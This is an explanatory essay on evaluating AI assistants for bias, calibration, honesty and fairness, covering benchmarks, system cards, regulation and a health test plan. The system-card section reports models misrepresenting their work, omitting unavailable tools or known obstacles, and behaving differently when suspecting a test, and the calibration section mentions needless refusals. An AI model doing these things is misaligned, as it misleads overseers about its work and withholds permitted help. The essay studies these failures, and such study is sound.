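Bias may also appear only after several messages. Older multi-turn tests script the user's messages in advance, so the next message may not fit the model's last reply. In *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini plays the user instead. It starts from one of 240 stereotypes, such as that women are emotional, and is told not to state it openly. It then writes each new message in response to the conversation so far. GPT-4o mini also judges whether each reply expresses or reinforces the stereotype.

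The researchers tested five open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one biased reply within five turns in 18.8% of conversations, compared with 4.2% when they asked it about the stereotype directly in a single message. In a further 8–11% of conversations, depending on the model, the first biased reply came between the sixth and tenth turns, so a five-turn test would miss it.

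The share of conversations with at least one biased reply grows as conversations get longer, even if the chance of a biased reply stays the same on each turn. With a 4.2% chance on each of five independent turns, 19% of conversations would contain at least one biased reply. That is almost exactly Llama's result, and the models' rates per turn showed no steady rise, so the results don't show that long conversations make models more biased. The cumulative figure still matters because users do have long conversations.

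The choice of protocol also affects which model looks best. On FairMT-Bench, an older scripted test, Gemma 3 12B had a lower average rate of biased conversations than Llama 3.1 8B (41% against 49%). With the simulated user, Gemma's rate was slightly higher (20.0% against 18.8%), though a gap that small could be chance.

### Are the names comparable?

Tests that swap names rely on the names differing only in what they suggest about a person. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, show that names often also differ in how many tokens a language model splits them into. A model may process "Emily" as one token but "Emilee" as two, "Emi" and "lee". Tokenizers, the software that splits the text, tend to give common strings their own token, so a single token is a rough sign that a name is familiar.

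Nayeem and Rafiei checked nearly 500,000 first names from Florida's voter register against the vocabularies of 12 model families. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all of them. Among fairly common names, 65% of those associated with white men were a single token in at least one vocabulary, but only 12% of those associated with Black women were. A test that compares these two groups of names may therefore also be comparing familiar names with unfamiliar ones.

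To test whether the number of tokens in a name matters, researchers formed 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one of two or three tokens. The names in a pair had the same associated race and gender and were similar in length and in how common they are. The researchers read the probabilities of certain adjectives from a middle layer of three small models. In prompts about a fellowship, a job, a patient and a loan, the single-token names shifted 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points of probability towards words that fit the task, such as "excellent" for the fellowship and "worried" for the patient.

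These shifts are small and don't show that people with familiar names get better answers. At the models' final layer, the hiring and health effects reversed, and the fellowship effect weakened. The researchers also couldn't see how often each name appeared in the training text, so tokens may not be the cause.

A tester could match names by their number of tokens as well as by group, but this changes what the test measures. If names associated with Black women are less familiar to a model, women with those names encounter that difference whenever they use it. Matched names are better for testing whether the model reacts to race, while a representative set of names better shows what happens to users.

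Adding a neutral word to test questions can serve as a further control. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second characteristic to existing questions, for example by changing "a woman" to "a Black woman". In one multiple-choice test with five models, adding "Black" changed the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.102, adding "white" changed it by 0.025, and adding the neutral word "standing" changed it by −0.008. An extra word alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

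### Errors by model judges

Multiple-choice benchmarks don't need a judge, but more realistic tests usually do. Researchers check model judges by comparing their verdicts with people's. In the study with the simulated user, three of the authors labelled 125 replies as biased or not, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o mini's in 79% of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds. Most replies are unbiased, so two raters who assigned labels at random, each at their usual rate, would agree on about 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

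$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa was 0.31 here, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hida and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be unreliable when one label is rare. AC1 for the same 125 replies is 0.70, with chance agreement estimated at only about 30%. The three people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.35 on a version of kappa for several raters and 0.76 on AC1, so a large part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as reinforcing a stereotype.

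When the annotators reviewed the disputed cases with the judge's reasons, agreement rose to 97%. Hida and colleagues rightly don't treat this as an independent check, because a plausible explanation can persuade people even when the verdict is wrong.

Mistakes also accumulate over a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of unbiased replies, it will flag at least one reply in 18% of ten-turn conversations that contain no bias.

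A judge that is unreliable on single replies may still be good enough for comparing averages. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues had ten models continue a text and GPT-5.2 score the bias of each continuation from 0 to 100. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 in 35 of 40 comparisons about whether an added characteristic raised or lowered the average score. But the human scores rose in 33 of the 40, so a judge that always answered "more biased" would have done nearly as well. Unlike such a judge, GPT-5.2 also identified five of the seven decreases. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction in 32 of 40 comparisons, but always answering "more biased" would have matched GPT-5.2 just as often.

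Agreement can also vary by group, as it did in OpenAI's name study, so a single overall figure may hide the comparisons on which a judge does worst.

### What a low score means

A low BBQ score supports the narrow claim that the model's answers to these questions, in this format, did not on balance lean towards common American stereotypes. Parrish and colleagues warn against concluding that such a model has no social biases. The score is weak evidence about how the model would answer the same questions in another format, and weaker evidence about stereotypes in other countries or the advice an assistant gives its users. An average over categories can also hide leanings in opposite directions. Because the questions have been public since 2021, newer models may have been trained on them.

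A high score is more informative than a low one, since one setting is enough to show that a bias exists. On ambiguous questions about age, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the stereotyped answer 19 to 39 percentage points more often than the opposite one, depending on the format. That is a good reason to investigate how it treats older users, although a model that guesses a grandfather can't use a phone won't necessarily give him worse help with one.

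Developers can also use a benchmark to compare versions of the same model if they keep the questions and format fixed. Otherwise, a new layout for the answer options alone might cause a fall from 0.12 to zero, like the gap between GLM 4.7 Flash's scores for physical appearance.

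## What should an evaluation of an assistant measure and report?

BBQ measures one property of a model, but anyone choosing an assistant has to weigh several. In the early 2020s, researchers began to build suites that test many properties together. HELM, released by a Stanford University group in 2022, covered accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. TrustLLM, from January 2024, tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Its principles also included transparency and accountability, which it didn't test.

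The models in those studies are long out of date, and so are many of the questions. The temptation to average the results into one trust score is still around, though. Take two invented assistants with scores out of 100:

| | Calibration | Explanations | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Assistant B | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 |

The averages are equal, but a user whom B serves badly would much prefer A. The ranking also depends on the weights. Counting calibration twice puts B ahead by 80 to 75, and counting fairness twice puts A ahead by 75 to 66. The data can't be used to determine which weighting is right, so a single score mostly hides someone's choice of weights.

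### What developers report now

Developers publish many of their own results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and known risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a chapter on hallucinations with a single test. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error and has the new model answer instead. It counts how many replies contain any error and how many repeat the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at the lowest reasoning settings.

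The questions come from real users, which is a big advantage over trivia. But OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in everyday use, because it picked conversations that had already gone wrong. This selection may also favor a new model. If many of the reported errors came from the model it is compared with, the new model would look better even if it made just as many mistakes overall, but different ones.

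Outsiders can't repeat this test because the conversations are private. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gave results on SimpleQA, whose questions are public. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49%, and the October version had 44% and 52%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two smaller models, again lists only the test on reported errors. Comparisons between companies therefore require shared tests such as AA-Omniscience, where Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers much less often than Claude Fable 5.2.

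Calibration is the clearest gap in developers' reports. Hu and colleagues checked the release reports of major models from ten developers, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The last one with calibration results was OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Judging by its contents list, the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't have a section on calibration either in its first nine chapters, which precede the assessment of dangerous capabilities.

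No section there covers whether ordinary explanations are faithful, but OpenAI tests whether the model reports its own work honestly. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Testers can check such statements against a record of what the model did, which is much easier than checking the reason for an opinion. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, a less encouraging result for anyone who relies on that reasoning.

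OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. According to the highlights in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of suspecting it was being tested, so its good results may not fully carry over to ordinary use.

The test settings also matter. OpenAI ran both honesty tests at maximum reasoning effort and without the standard instructions that its own products add to discourage such behaviour. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, all safety tests used the lowest reasoning settings, because the vast majority of usage happens there. Both choices are defensible, but the honesty tests examine the chat model, while the safety tests come closer to the assistant people use. A ratio from the honesty tests therefore may not hold for the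 assistant.

None of those nine chapters has a section on first-person fairness or political slant. OpenAI has studied both elsewhere, including in its experiment with users' names. In October 2025 it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor measure of bias in answers about abortion or taxes. Anthropic's test from November 2025 is a better one. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and checks whether the model treats both sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and GPT-5 89%. These models are now old, and a test of opposing requests can't detect whether an assistant's memory of a user tilts its answers towards that user's party.

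### A grading rule that changes the winner

The Astra card is more thorough on health. HealthBench grades replies to health questions against a list of criteria, and longer replies have more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore adjusts the score for length:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 2.99 \times \frac{\text{length} - 2000}{500}$$

Length is the average number of characters per reply. A reply longer than 2,000 characters loses points and a shorter one gains some.

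| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Average length | 2,313 | 1,764 | 1,760 |
| Adjusted score | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 has the best raw score but the worst length-adjusted score. OpenAI publishes both scores and the answer lengths, so readers can see that the ranking depends on the adjustment. The adjustment is sensible because people trust longer answers more, even when those answers are no more accurate. On HealthBench Professional, a harder version for clinicians' questions, Astra leads both before (68.2) and after (64.7) the adjustment.

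OpenAI also revised Astra's health results 19 days after publication because it had run the test with the wrong configuration, and it recorded the correction in a change log. But neither score measures whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, or whether different users got equally good advice.

### Four kinds of miscalibration

Hu and colleagues want evaluations to report calibration as standard. They use the term more broadly than usual, calling a model miscalibrated whenever the distribution it produces differs from the one it should match. They distinguish four kinds of miscalibration.

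| Kind | What the tester examines | What it should match | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Repeated outputs | Probabilities given in the prompt | Too many sevens among "random" numbers |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | Certainty that "strawberry" has two Rs |
| Distributional | The range of outputs | The range of valid answers | Black characters who all talk alike |
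| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability | How well it actually does | A thousand tokens of reasoning about 2 + 3 |

When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may say 7 more than 60% of the time. If it says 7 exactly 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly, half of its answers would have to change to give each number its proper 10%. The cause isn't ignorance of probability, since a model that has been told a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure, but its simulated tosses don't follow it. This also matters for estimating confidence, because some methods rely on repeated samples.

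Semantic miscalibration is the ordinary kind, a mismatch between confidence and correctness. Examples include a model confidently saying that "strawberry" has two Rs and a model hesitating over a correct answer.

The distributional kind concerns questions with many good answers. Models asked for a story with a Black protagonist have filled it with words like "finna" and "chile", as if all Black Americans spoke the same way. Each story may be fine on its own, so the problem appears only when someone reads many of them. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that each stage of post-training makes a model's output less varied, and that larger models can be less varied than smaller ones.

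Metacognitive miscalibration affects how a model acts. A model may spend a thousand tokens on 2 + 3 because it misjudges the difficulty, answer a question about today's news from memory because it misjudges what it knows, or refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because it misjudges the danger. Such mistakes can make agents (assistants that carry out long tasks by themselves) less successful and more expensive to run. In one study of coding agents, choosing the solutions with less overthinking raised success rates by up to 30% and cut computing costs by 43%.

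Every benchmark result should come with a calibration measure such as ECE or the Brier score. Open-ended tasks should also come with a measure of variety, such as the share of word sequences that are unique. Developers should resume publishing calibration curves, which plot accuracy against confidence. Researchers should build a suite that covers all four kinds.

The case for reporting is strongest for semantic calibration, where the measures exist and a developer could report them with the next release. The report would have to name the method used to obtain the confidence figures and give the Brier score or AUROC alongside ECE, because ECE alone is easy to game.

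Distributional calibration is much harder to report because somebody has to decide what the right range of answers is, and for stories or career advice there may be no agreed range. Counting unique word sequences doesn't solve the problem, since a model can raise that number by writing nonsense.

Hu and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the four kinds are separate problems that need separate fixes. They reply that web search, output filters and similar fixes leave the model's faulty representation of its own uncertainty in place. This reply goes further than their evidence. They say elsewhere that the framework is diagnostic and doesn't identify a single cause. The coin example also suggests that a model can have the right probability available and still not act on it, so teaching it to state better percentages might not improve its stories.

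Another objection is that calibration will improve as models do. A study cited in reply found that, among models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, larger ones accumulated errors during generation at about the same rate as smaller ones. That result concerns the text a model generates, not whether its confidence in an answer is justified. On exam questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training harmed the calibration of larger models less. Progress may therefore help with confidence in answers but not with errors that accumulate during generation, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

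Finally, a confidence figure is useful even though many users want the best answer without hedging. A developer can hide the figure from users and still use it to decide when the assistant should search, ask a question or involve a person.

### Repairs that cause damage elsewhere

An evaluation needs to report more than one property if improving one makes another worse. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) considers five goals (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty). For each of the ten pairs, Cresswell finds cases where pursuing either goal harms the other.

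Making a system's uncertainty estimates equally reliable across groups can widen the gap in how useful they are. Some systems express uncertainty by listing possible answers and guaranteeing that the right one is included, say, 90% of the time. Suppose a diagnostic tool lists two conditions for each patient, and the list contains the right one for 94% of patients from a large group and 80% from a smaller one. To reach 90% for the smaller group, the tool might have to list four conditions. Both groups then have the same guarantee, but people choose better from short lists, so doctors get less help with patients from the smaller group.

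Protecting privacy during training can make a model less fair. A standard method limits how much any one example can change the model, and then adds random noise. Examples from an underrepresented group tend to produce larger errors, so they would normally cause larger changes. The limit therefore reduces the influence of the examples the model has most to learn from, and the accuracy gap between groups grows. Checking for unequal treatment can also put privacy at risk, because the developer usually has to collect data on race, gender or age.

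Explanations can undermine both fairness and the communication of uncertainty. Cresswell cites experiments in which explanations of a classifier's decisions were more faithful for some groups than others. An explanation can also make a prediction seem more certain than it is, which fits the over-reliance that Kim and colleagues observed.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, and Cresswell deliberately left out cases where improving one property helps another. One example for each pair proves that harm is possible, but not that it is common or large. Cresswell does mention that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data to reduce hallucinations can make it worse at abstaining. Other results for language models are mixed. Prompting models to avoid bias lowered their difference awareness, but Damani and colleagues improved calibration on familiar questions with almost no loss of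 accuracy.

Cresswell advises developers to list the properties that matter, rank them and choose a measure for each before they build a system. After every change, they should rerun all the tests, not only the one for the property they were trying to improve. This advice applies regardless of how common the conflicts are.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models, for assistants and for certain uses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't require developers to publish a calibration error, a faithfulness score or a comparison between groups of users. An assistant's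 provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

The Act's duties that relate most closely to uncertainty, explanation and fairness apply only to high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and grading exams. Providers of these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must also check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the system so that the organizations using it can interpret its output. They may process sensitive personal data to detect bias under strict conditions, which partly addresses the conflict between fairness and privacy.

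A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A company that turns a general-purpose assistant into a high-risk tool, such as one for screening job applicants, takes on the duties of a high-risk provider.

American federal policy has concentrated on what the government buys. An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on it that December. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order is unusual in requiring models to express uncertainty as a condition of purchase, but it sets no numerical standard and doesn't bind companies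 that sell only to the public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 risk management framework also covers explainability and harmful bias, but it is voluntary.

### A test plan for health questions

Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that answers the public's health questions. In the EU, a general assistant isn't classed as high-risk just because people ask it about symptoms, although one sold for diagnosis may count as a medical device. The company therefore has to decide for itself what to measure. It should test the finished product, including its hidden instructions, search and memory, at the reasoning setting most users get.

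| Concern | Test | Comparison | Number reported | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 500 cases, each with and without a decisive detail | Stated confidence against clinicians' verdicts, and complete cases against incomplete ones | Brier score and ECE, and the share of incomplete cases answered without a question | True advice that omits a dangerous drug interaction |
| Explanation | The same case with one detail changed | Details that changed the advice against details the explanation cites | Share of decisive details cited, and of irrelevant ones | An influence nobody thought to vary |
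| Fairness | The same urgent case under different names, dialects and stored profiles | Differences between groups against differences between repeated runs | Share of urgent cases sent to emergency care, by group | Unequal help that begins with the second message |

Hu and colleagues suggested the paired cases for studying premature closure, which is settling on a diagnosis too early. In one pair, a person with a headache asks whether ibuprofen is safe. The complete version says that they are healthy and take no other medicine, while the incomplete one leaves this out, so the assistant should ask. Both versions are necessary because an assistant that answered every message with a question would do perfectly on the incomplete cases. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, so assistants may well do badly on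 the incomplete cases.

Suppose the assistant answers 95% of the complete cases and 60% of the incomplete ones. In 300 of the 500 incomplete cases, it has given advice without a detail that could change it. The fix depends on the confidence it stated in those answers. If it stated about 90%, the problem is its overconfidence. If it stated 40%, its confidence reflected the missing detail but it answered anyway, so the developer should change the rule for when to ask. In a third version of the case, the user could mention kidney disease early in a long conversation and ask about ibuprofen twenty messages later, because models can lose track of such details while sounding just as confident.

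The company should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and state the penalty it applied for wrong answers. It should also repeat part of the test in other formats to measure how much the scores change.

To evaluate explanations, the tester changes one detail at a time, such as the patient's age, a current medicine or a brother's opinion that the problem is only stress. The tester must run each version several times. Suppose 200 of 1,000 details change the advice, and the explanations cite 150 of them (75%). The explanations also cite 80 of the 800 details that make no difference (10%). The tester needs the second figure to detect an assistant that lists everything it was told. As a further check, an observer could predict the advice in the next case, with and without seeing the explanation.

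For fairness, the symptoms stay the same and only medically irrelevant details change. A separate set should cover details that ought to change the advice, such as pregnancy, so that an assistant can't pass by ignoring who the patient is. If the company tests 400 urgent cases per group, and the assistant recommends emergency care in 94% of those written in mainstream English and 90% of those in another dialect, the margin of error for the difference is

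$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{400} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{400}} \approx 0.037$$

The 4-point gap is just larger than the 3.7-point margin. With 100 cases per group, the margin would be 7.5 points, and the company might have wrongly reported finding no difference. Using the same cases for both groups usually narrows the margin somewhat. The company should also calculate the Brier score and ECE for each group.

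The company should rank these results by importance before it sees them, as Cresswell advises. For example, a new version might answer only 20% of the incomplete cases without asking, down from 60%, but send 85% of the urgent cases in the second dialect to emergency care, down from 90%. If the company ranked missed emergencies first, it shouldn't release that version until it has fixed the drop in emergency referrals.
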